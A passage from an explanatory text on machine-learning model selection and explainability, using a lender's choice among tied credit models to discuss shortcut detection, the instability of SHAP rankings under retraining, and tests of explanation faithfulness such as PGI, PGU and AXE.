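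Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could do well on the outside data partly by recognising men. Altering the images is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on finding a hospital where the shortcut fails.

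A developer can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", models that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the kinds of shortcuts that the detectives were built to detect.

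### Turning a suspicion into a test

The X-ray study suggests a procedure for choosing among tied models:

1. Read the explanations of every candidate. List the inputs that have weight but should not matter, like the markers, and those that will change in use, like the lender's application channel.
2. For each input on the list, work out what would happen to the model's predictions if the suspicion were correct.
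3. Run that test on all the candidates, using altered data, outside data or both. Include a control, such as the random patches.
4. Choose on the test results.

The lender had already noticed B's use of the application channel when it split the gap in mean scores. It doesn't yet have applications from the redesigned channels, so it shuffles the channel field among its 10,000 held-out applicants and measures accuracy again.

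| Model | Accuracy before shuffling | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| B | 84.0% | 79.5% |
| C | 83.8% | 83.6% |

B makes 450 more mistakes than before, which puts it more than four percentage points behind both A and C. The lender's tolerance was one point, so B is no longer tied with them. If A and C disagree on about as many applicants as before, a 90% confidence interval for the gap between them runs from about 0 to 0.8 points, which is within the tolerance, so they are still tied. C has the best adverse impact ratio, so the lender has no reason yet to prefer another model.

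The small losses for A and C show that both use the channel slightly, but it contributed too little to their gaps in mean score to appear in figures rounded to two decimals.

Shuffling only approximates the redesign. It assumes that the channel will still vary between applicants but will no longer provide information about them. If the redesign moves everyone to a single app, a better test is to give all applicants the same channel value. The watermark experiment suggests that the two tests can give quite different results, so the lender should run both. Neither test accounts for a change in who applies.

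If shuffling had barely changed B's accuracy, the lender could have dropped its suspicion and kept B as a candidate. A false alarm adds only one extra test, but a shortcut missing from the list is more dangerous because nobody tests for it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the reviewer doesn't already suspect. They trained image models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds, using a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a larger standard one. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

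They then checked that each model had learned what they intended. They took images that the model assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured how often the model switched to the shortcut's class. A model counted as "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and as "normal" if, for every shortcut, it switched less than 10% of the time.

The team tested three kinds of explanation:

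- Four feature attribution methods, which produce heatmaps like the saliency maps in the X-ray study.
- TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user names in advance.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images that most affected a prediction.

They compared the heatmaps of models that rely on the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. They used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. On the bone-age task, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81, so a reviewer who knew about the tag could have confirmed that the models relied on it.

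But normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same tagged images. On the dog breeds, the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart. With the simplest method, the normal model's heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better (0.76) than those of the model that relied on the tag (0.71), so a reviewer could easily have rejected the wrong model.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them. It missed the blur even when the team tested for it, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal that a shortcut existed.

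The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, usually with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. The team told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
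|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when participants were given a warning. Heatmaps and TCAV still helped somewhat, moving people from leaning towards deployment to being undecided, but an undecided reviewer with a deadline may well approve the model.

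### Replies and newer tests

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, fairly object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. On bone-age images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the heatmaps of spurious and normal models. That is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ, but the scores alone don't show whether anyone could have used the difference.

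Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on a dataset of three-dimensional scenes. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with heatmaps for images that contained no shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong.

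So explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it in them. But extracting that information took 70 models known to have the shortcut and 70 known not to have it, and a lender that could produce those models would already know what the shortcut was. The result supports developing better tools more than it supports relying on a person to review heatmaps.

A newer test, the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, gave a worse result for heatmaps. They applied five attribution methods to all of their networks and measured how much importance fell on the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when a watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of which images the network had been trained on. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or pure noise explained only 2% to 3% of the variation.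 The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in the test image. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information from any model. When the team reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, some methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark, although the pictures were unchanged.

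The X-ray study's saliency maps came from an extension of Integrated Gradients, one of the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested. Such maps tend to pick out sharp, bright details like markers and arrows, so the maps alone would have been weak evidence. Swapping the markers gave much better evidence because it changed the networks' predictions.

Other recent work tries to make explanations more useful for this purpose. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that some shortcuts are invisible, since models can detect a patient's sex in images where people can't. It proposes auditing attribution maps statistically instead of inspecting them one by one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses explanations to find shortcuts and label the affected images in four medical tasks. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that edits chest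 X-rays, which makes tests like the marker swap easier to run on many images.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a known shortcut. The researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the method's maps concentrated more on it. Clark and colleagues looked for this behaviour in older methods and mostly did not find it, though in both studies the researchers knew which shortcut to look for.

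The lender is in a somewhat better position than a radiologist because its model's inputs have names. A reviewer will at least see "application channel" in the list and can ask what will happen to it. Almost all of this evidence comes from images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings extend to other kinds of data. Still, a lending model could exploit something that no list would show clearly, such as which fields applicants tend to leave blank. The lender should therefore run some tests that don't depend on an explanation, such as measuring accuracy on the most recent months or on a region left out of training. It should also ask its staff which parts of the application process are about to change.

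### Replacements when a model fails

Even a careful lender may discover a shortcut only after deployment. If it has kept other tied models, it can switch to one of them without retraining. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) calls this *reactive robustness* and studies it for adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to get a wrong decision. In lending, applicants might learn that one channel leads to higher scores and all start using it.

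A replacement helps only if it makes different decisions. Write L′(f) for the share of altered cases that model f gets wrong, and H′(f, g) for the share on which models f and g disagree. Then

|L′(f) − L′(g)| ≤ H′(f, g)

because one model can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree. A standby that agreed with B on 99% of the shuffled applications could be at most one percentage point more accurate than B, and so would be almost no help. C is 4.1 points more accurate, so it must disagree with B on at least 410 of the 10,000.

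Hsu and colleagues tested this on sparse decision trees. They attacked the best tree in each Rashomon set with every small change that would make it err, then ran the other trees on the same altered cases. Trees that had disagreed more with the best one on the original data tended to be more accurate under attack. There can be many trees to choose from, as Parikh cites more than 1,000 within 1% of the best on the COMPAS data.

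They also prove that a Rashomon set stays valid under very small shifts in the kinds of people who apply. Any model within ε/2 of the best before the shift is within ε of the best afterwards, if the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε²/8. If a single normally distributed input moves by d standard deviations and nothing else changes, the divergence is d²/2, so d can be at most ε/2. With a tolerance of two percentage points, average income could move by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The proof also assumes that applicants with the same recorded data are as likely to repay as before, which is false when a shortcut breaks. The lender would still have to test its standby models on new data.

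Keeping a varied set of models weakens privacy if outsiders can see them, because each model reveals something about its training data and models that differ reveal more together. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records, released up to 200 trees one after another, and used an existing attack to reconstruct the records. The reconstruction was more accurate when the released trees differed a lot than when they were similar to the best one.

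A lender with tens of thousands of records is probably less exposed than this, and the leak requires access to the models. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish the leak from the risk that an attacker learns whether a particular person was in the data. Their results suggest that this second risk is limited for large datasets. The lender can keep standby models for its own use at little risk, but it should weigh the leak before giving a large and varied collection to outside auditors or publishing it. Any standby must also meet the lender's other requirements. Model A did well in the shuffling test, but its adverse impact ratio is only 0.70, so the lender would do better to look for another model that is as fair as C but makes different decisions.

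## When explanations disagree or change on retraining

So far the lender has read one list of inputs for each model. Explanation methods often disagree, so a second method might produce a different list for the same model, and the lender would have to work out how to describe that model. The list might also be different next month if the lender has retrained the model by then, and in that case the model itself has usually changed.

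### Different methods applied to one model

Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain a single prediction by a neural network that had classed a patient as diabetic.

| Method | Inputs pushing towards diabetes | Inputs pushing away |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Diabetes pedigree function (family history) | none highlighted |
| SHAP | Glucose | BMI |
| LIME | Glucose, BMI | Insulin |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose, BMI | Blood pressure |

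Three of the four methods rank glucose among the most important features, so the disagreement is only partial. But the patient's BMI lowers the prediction under SHAP and raises it under LIME and Integrated Gradients.

Methods can disagree like this without any of them being wrong. Take model m from the two-input example, which scores applicants as 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2, and an applicant whose income is 0.1 below average and whose postcode score is 0.8 below average. The score is −0.24, so the lender refuses the application. Three methods give these explanations:

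| Method | Income | Postcode score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, inputs treated as independent | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| SHAP, correlation kept | 0.20 | −0.44 |

The gradient is the change in the score per unit of change in an input, so it ranks income first for every applicant. SHAP measures how far the applicant's own values moved the score, and this applicant's income is nearly average, so the postcode score ranks first. The two versions of SHAP give income opposite signs. In the version that keeps the correlation, the expected income for someone with this postcode score is 0.72 below average. The applicant's actual income is much higher, so it counts in their favour.

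*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to choices such as the baseline for comparison or what it means for an input to be absent. It argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods handle interactions and dependence between inputs. It divides the cases into regions where these effects matter less and the methods agree more. A method can also describe the model incorrectly, and detecting this takes a separate test.

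*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, held to learn how often practitioners see explanations disagree and how they respond. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

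The team turned these concerns into measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If the table for the diabetic patient shows the top three inputs for LIME and Integrated Gradients, their feature agreement is 2/3, because they share glucose and BMI. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

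In a separate online study, the team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One of the earlier interviewees described two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. This reaction is natural but risky as a rule, because a reviewer who always believes the more sensible explanation will never find evidence against a model.

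A lender choosing among models can avoid part of the problem because it mainly needs to compare them. It should explain every candidate with the same method and settings, then check whether a second method ranks the candidates in the same order. In the two-input example, all three methods in the table rank m' above m in reliance on the postcode score. If two methods rank the candidates differently on an input, the lender can change that input and measure the effect, as it did with B's application channel.

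### One method applied to retrained models

An explanation can also change while the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and found that different types of model can have different explanations even when their predictions agree. This also happens with a single type of model when only the random seed changes.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. Two of the inputs, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their *flip rate*, or how often retraining reverses their order, was 48%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

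Some of this instability could come from the explanation method, since some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling. To check, the team explained one neural network 20 times with different samples. About 11% of input pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. The choice of test cases also affects stability. With the boosted trees, 37% of pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set, and 23% when all shared one.

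### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of inputs can have all three of these properties when inputs are correlated in a certain way:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

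The proof needs one premise, which they call the Rashomon property. For some pair of inputs, the training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first input and another that gives more to the second. Models m and m' are such a pair, so they can stand in for the general case:

1. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it must put either income or the postcode score first. Say it puts income first.
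3. Because it is stable, it must also put income first for m'.
4. But m' gives more importance to the postcode score, so a faithful ranking must put the postcode score first. This is a contradiction.

If the postcode score had ranked first, the same argument would apply with m in place of m'. The team also checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

The proof is short because stability is a very strong requirement. A single ranking must fit every model, including models that work differently, so a stable ranking could not help anyone choose between m and m'.

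Other results in the paper need more assumptions. The flip rate is exactly 50% only if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. If one input is more important on average, the flip rate is about

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap in importance, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap equal to its standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16%, and a gap twice as large gives 2%. The formula assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed. Across 1,325 pairs from six datasets, it fitted well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5. Below that it predicted a flip rate of 40% on average, while the actual rate was 18%.

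The paper also predicts how much boosted trees exaggerate the importance of whichever of two correlated inputs they happen to use first. If the correlation is ρ, that input should appear 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, equally good one. This assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits on an input, and that the first input absorbs all the information the two share. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The team describes these predictions as correct only to an order of magnitude, and even that seems to overstate their accuracy for highly correlated inputs.

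### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models reversed the order of any pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

They call 68% a conservative figure, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, which pushes the figure up. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If ten such pairs behaved independently, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 54%. This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more inputs were unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones. Unstable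 pairs were common in the survey, but most rankings may still be reliable.

Retraining can change which of two correlated inputs ranks as more important, mainly when the two are about equally important. On 32,581 loans from LendingClub, three pairs of inputs were correlated, but the order within each pair was stable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so retraining did not reverse their order. In data on Taiwanese credit cards, the bills for two consecutive months had a correlation of about 0.95, and their order was hard to settle even after averaging over 25 models.

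Explanations of single decisions can be even less stable. In a simulation with five correlated income inputs, the main reason for refusal depended, for 43% of refused applicants, on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

### Audits of proxy use

The same paper applies the theorem to audits. Suppose an auditor concludes that a lender uses postcode as a proxy for race if postcode outranks income in one trained model. If the two inputs are correlated and equally important on average, the audit will reach that conclusion about half the time, and audits of two separately trained models will contradict each other about half the time. Caraker and colleagues call the audit a coin flip and write that its conclusion depends on the random seed instead of on the model's actual reliance on the protected feature.

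That last claim goes too far, because although the seed helps to determine which model the lender gets, that model's reliance on postcodes is a fact about the model. Two auditors who apply the same method to the same deployed model should get the same answer, apart from sampling noise. The paper says elsewhere that the theorem describes a set of models, not a single deployed one. The theorem does give auditors a good reason not to assume that their findings about one model apply to the next version.

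The result also concerns rankings, which are a poor test of proxy use because a postcode can rank below income and still lower the scores of applicants from protected groups. An auditor can instead measure how much the postcode contributes to the gap between groups, whatever its rank.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages each input's absolute SHAP value over all of them. The lender can still deploy a single model, because only the explanation uses the average. To decide whether two inputs are tied, the analyst takes the difference in importance D between them in each model and calculates

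Z = |mean of D| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of D across the models. If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports the inputs as tied.

On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Inputs that are closer in importance need more models. To bring the flip rate of the averages down to 5%, the analyst needs about

M = 2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

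The formula gives about 25 models when the gap is a third of its standard deviation, and about 120 for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, where the gap is only 0.15 of its standard deviation. With 25 models, the flip rate for this pair was still 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so every average of 50 was probably the same.

Even when two inputs' averages differ clearly, a single model may rank them in the opposite order. If Z is 1.96 with 25 models, the average gap is about 0.39 of the gap's standard deviation across models, and the flip-rate formula implies that about 35% of single models would reverse the order. A low Z doesn't prove that two inputs are interchangeable, because a real difference can look like a tie when there are too few models, as in the test of tied accuracy.

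### A fixed model or a training recipe

An average over many models describes what a training recipe tends to produce, which may be quite different from the model in use. If the lender averaged each feature's contribution to the gap in mean score across models A, B and C, it would get 0.027 for the postcode and 0.017 for the application channel. None of the three models has these figures. The average would hide A's use of postcodes and B's use of the channel, which were the lender's reasons for doubting those models.

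If the lender deploys one fixed model, it should therefore explain only that model. Retrained models really do differ, and the lender uses those differences when it chooses among them. C's adverse impact ratio is still 0.85, even though another seed might have produced a model with a lower ratio.

A lender that retrains every month is choosing a training procedure, which includes the data, the permitted inputs, the type of model, the settings and the random choices. An explanation of today's model is then a poor guide to next month's. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because the data still change. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and varied only the rows used for training, the importance order of many pairs of inputs still changed. They also simulated repeated retraining, adding 5% noise to the data each time, and the rank correlation of the importances fell from 1 to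 0.65 by the tenth round and to 0.18 by the 31st. A month of new applications is probably less disruptive than that much noise.

The lender retrains C ten times with the same recipe but new seeds and resampled data. The postcode is among the top three inputs in 4 of the 10 resulting models, although it contributed nothing to the gap in the version of C that the lender selected. Ten retrainings give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But if the rate is 40% and each monthly retraining is independent, the chance that the postcode stays out of the top three for a whole year is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%.

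The lender therefore has to check C again after each retraining. A high rank for the postcode doesn't prove that the new model is less fair, so the lender should also count approvals again. It could train several models each month and deploy one that passes the checks. It could also remove the postcode from the permitted inputs, although other inputs might then take over its role.

Even if the postcode had appeared in none of the ten models, the true rate could still be as high as about one in four. A lender needs many more retrainings to rule out a problem than to detect one.

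### Explanations that depend on the settings searched

The settings that a developer tries can also change the explanation, even when the seed has no effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026; first posted December 2025) shows this with models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Researchers often report the most important genes in such a model as a biological finding.

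The models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. For given data and a given penalty, there is only one best model, so changing the seed has no effect. Bensmail fitted models with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Average accuracy was about 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But they relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

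The study then simulated a common way of reporting results, in which a researcher tries a grid of penalties, averages the resulting models' explanations and reports the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of the 50 reported genes were also in the top 50 of a single fitted model. The position of the grid's centre largely determined which model this was, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports that used a conventional grid. Such a grid recovered about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly penalised models, and moving its centre towards those models raised this to about 9.

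For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the reported list also combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model they had fitted. The result was worse in a reconstruction of a published study with 20 refits on resampled patients. Even the refit closest to the averaged list contained only 23 of the list's 50 genes, and none of the 50 appeared in every refit.

This is a serious problem for using averages to explain a particular model, but it does not directly refute DASH, which averages absolute values. Bensmail averaged signed values, so positive and negative contributions could cancel. The effect also depends on model type, since boosted trees trained on the same data with different seeds mostly agreed on one explanation. Still, a lender that varied only the seed would have seen perfect agreement among the logistic regressions and missed the effect of the penalty.

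### A procedure for the lender

1. **Compare methods on the same model.** Use the same applicants and baseline, and record the settings. If the methods disagree about an input that affects the choice, find out whether they measure different things, then change the input and measure the effect.
2. **Retrain each shortlisted recipe.** Vary everything that will vary in use, including the data and any settings that the developers will search again. Explain all the models with one method on one fixed set of applicants.
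3. **Report ranges.** Give the deployed model's own figure for each important input, next to the range across retrained models. For C, the lender would add that the postcode reached the top three in 4 of 10 retrainings.
4. **Do not rank inputs that cannot be separated.** If retraining keeps reversing the order of two correlated inputs, describe the recipe's reliance on them as a group and report their combined importance. The deployed model's own figures can still appear separately, with a note that their order may change at the next retraining.

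## Testing whether an explanation is true to its model

The lender doubts model A because SHAP values attribute much of its gap between groups to postcodes. If those values misdescribe A, the doubts are misplaced, and the same kind of error could make a worse model look harmless. Comparing several explanation methods isn't enough, since they can agree and all be wrong, so the lender needs to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

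It is hard to test whether an explanation is true to its model, because anyone who knew how a complex model reached its decisions would not need the explanation. Many researchers skip such tests. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence that the methods worked. Most existing tests either compare an explanation with a supposed correct answer or alter the inputs and check whether the model's output changes.

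### Comparison with a correct answer

For a linear model, testers often treat the coefficients as the correct explanation. They score an explanation by how well its top inputs, their order and their signs match the coefficients.

Suppose two models have coefficients of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) on income and the postcode score. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, as in the two-input example, the models make the same decision for about 99% of applicants. Income counts 2.3 times as much as the postcode score in the first model and 1.7 times as much in the second. An explanation that gives income 0.6 and the postcode score 0.2 has the right order and signs for both models, so it gets full marks for both. It would also get full marks for a model with coefficients of (0.99, 0.01), which almost ignores the postcode score. A lender could not use these marks to tell the models apart.

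This problem arises only between models that rank their inputs in the same order, and comparing sizes instead of ranks would avoid it. But using fixed coefficients also makes the "correct" answer the same for every applicant. The applicant in the earlier example had an income 0.1 below average and a postcode score 0.8 below. For model m, SHAP gave −0.08 to income and −0.16 to the postcode score, which is exactly how far each input moved the model's score. Judged against m's coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, both signs and the order are wrong, so this explanation would get no marks.

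Testers often mark the object in an image and give higher scores to explanations that highlight it. If a network recognised dogs by a watermark, a heatmap that highlighted the dog would score well but misrepresent how the network recognises dogs.

### Altering the inputs

The other kind of test needs no correct answer. *PGI* measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when the tester perturbs the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, so a large change is good. *PGU* does the same with the inputs ranked lowest, so a small change is good.

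Tests of this kind can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 60 points to anyone who has a guarantor or large savings (having both adds nothing) and 30 points for a long time in one job. An applicant with all three scores 90. Two explanations name one input each:

| Input named | Score without that input | Score with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 90 | 60 |
| Long time in one job | 60 | 30 |

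Removing the guarantor doesn't change the score, because the savings earn the same points, so the explanation that names the job does better on a removal test. But if a test keeps only the named input, the explanation that names the guarantor does better, because the guarantor alone preserves 60 of the 90 points and the job alone preserves only 30.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. They argue that the tests check different claims, and that testers have to justify their choice of test by what the explanation will be used to claim. This seems right. If the lender wants to say that a model depends on postcodes, it should change the postcodes. If it wants to tell an applicant that a low income was enough for a refusal, it should keep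 the income and replace everything else.

The size of the alteration also matters. Suppose a model approves everyone with above-average income and ignores postcodes, and an applicant is two standard deviations above average on both. If the tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the applicant's income, the decision changes about once in 30,000 tries. PGI is almost zero for the correct explanation, just as it is for one that names the postcode. With a standard deviation of 2, the decision changes 16% of the time and the test works, but many of the altered applicants no longer resemble anyone in the data. Rawal and colleagues found the same problem in a similar simulation, and noted that a tester can't choose the right amount of noise without knowing roughly what the explanation should be.

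They also object that these tests give higher scores to explanation methods that resemble the test. LIME does well on a test that perturbs cases at random and checks a linear prediction, because LIME works in a similar way. If the perturbations are very small, the gradient gets the best possible score. If the tester replaces inputs with their averages and uses suitable weights, SHAP gets it. In a comparison of seven explanation methods on four datasets, a method that produced random numbers ranked high on PGI and PGU.

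### Three principles and a test built on them

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging explanations:

- *Local contextualization*: the best explanation should depend on the case. Scoring every applicant against the same coefficients violates this.
- *Model relativism*: the best explanation should depend on the model. This is the principle that Rawal and colleagues apply to tied models in their 2026 paper.
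- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic cases. PGI and PGU violate this because they rely on altered ones.

Their own test, *AXE*, is supposed to satisfy all three. It rests on the idea that a good explanation names the inputs from which someone could predict the model's output:

1. For one applicant, take the n inputs with the largest importance in the explanation, ignoring their signs.
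2. Find the k real cases that are most similar to the applicant on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the applicant from its outputs for those cases. The actual outcomes, such as who repaid, play no part.
4. Repeat this for every applicant, using the inputs that the applicant's own explanation names. The score is the share of outputs predicted correctly.

Someone who uses a small k should also exclude the applicant's own record from the similar cases, because with k = 1 the applicant could be their own nearest neighbour. The published procedure does not include this step.

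For the example model that uses only income, an explanation naming income scores close to 1 because people with similar incomes all get the same decision. An explanation naming the postcode would score about 0.5 if postcodes were unrelated to income.

AXE can also compare explanations of a single prediction, although less reliably. For the diabetic patient whose four explanations disagreed, Rawal and colleagues report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for gradients. They used five similar patients, so the difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is one patient.

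### AXE and models that hide discrimination

Researchers have built discriminatory models whose SHAP or LIME explanations point to a harmless input. Rawal and colleagues used ten such models to compare AXE with PGI and PGU. The models for German Credit favoured men, and those for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime favoured white people. For each model, they checked whether the explanation that named the protected feature scored higher than the false ones.

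| Dataset | Models | AXE correct | PGI correct | PGU correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

AXE's margins were wide, with correct explanations scoring at least 0.955 and false ones at most 0.765. In two of PGU's seven failures, the correct explanation outscored only one of two false ones. The count favors PGI because it considers only the false explanations that the models were designed to produce. On all four COMPAS models, PGI scored explanations that named some other irrelevant input higher than the correct ones.

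However, this was an easy test for AXE. The team built the explanations by hand, and each named a single important input. A lender has only the explanations its tools produce, and all of them may be wrong. Each model also based its decisions on the protected feature alone, so anyone who knew that feature could predict almost every output. A real lending model combines dozens of inputs, none of which would predict its decisions so well on its own.

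### Limits of AXE

An input can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use that input. The table shows the share of decisions that AXE would recover in the two-input example if an explanation named only one input, assuming many applicants and a majority vote among a large number of similar cases.

| Coefficients (income, postcode score) | Explanation names income | Explanation names the postcode score |
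|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 (model m') | 88% | 97% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 86% |

For m', the correct explanation scores only nine points higher than the wrong one. A reviewer who saw only the wrong explanation, with its score of 88%, could easily accept it. In the last row, an explanation that names the postcode score reproduces 86% of the decisions of a model that doesn't use it.

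A comparison of ranks could not tell apart the models in the two middle rows, and AXE hardly does better. The same explanation scores highest for both models, and the scores differ by only about one point, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 applicants. AXE scores depend only on which inputs are at the top of an explanation, so getting their relative weights right does not raise the score. Signs don't affect the score either, so an explanation in which a postcode helped an applicant would score the same as one in which it hurt.

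AXE can even score an input that the model ignores above one that it uses. Suppose a model adds up salary and savings, which are unrelated to each other and equally spread, and approves everyone with an above-average total. The model doesn't use the postcode score, but that score has a correlation of 0.95 with the total. AXE can recover 75% of the decisions from salary alone and about 90% from the postcode score alone. Scoring the top two inputs instead of one would fix this example, but the lender rarely knows how many inputs to score.

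AXE also does not measure how a model behaves on unusual inputs. If two models make the same decision about every recorded applicant, a given explanation gets the same score for both. AXE therefore could not have distinguished the two credit models that Black and colleagues cite, which made identical predictions although only one relied on gender.

Rawal and colleagues deliberately exclude unusual inputs. They have a good argument for this when explaining past decisions, because a model's response to an applicant who could not exist seems irrelevant to a real refusal. But a lender worried about next year's applicants needs to know what happens when familiar patterns break, for example if postcodes are no longer linked to income. The lender could use AXE to screen explanations, then alter the inputs they list and test whether the model's decisions change.

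### Checking explanations against tied models

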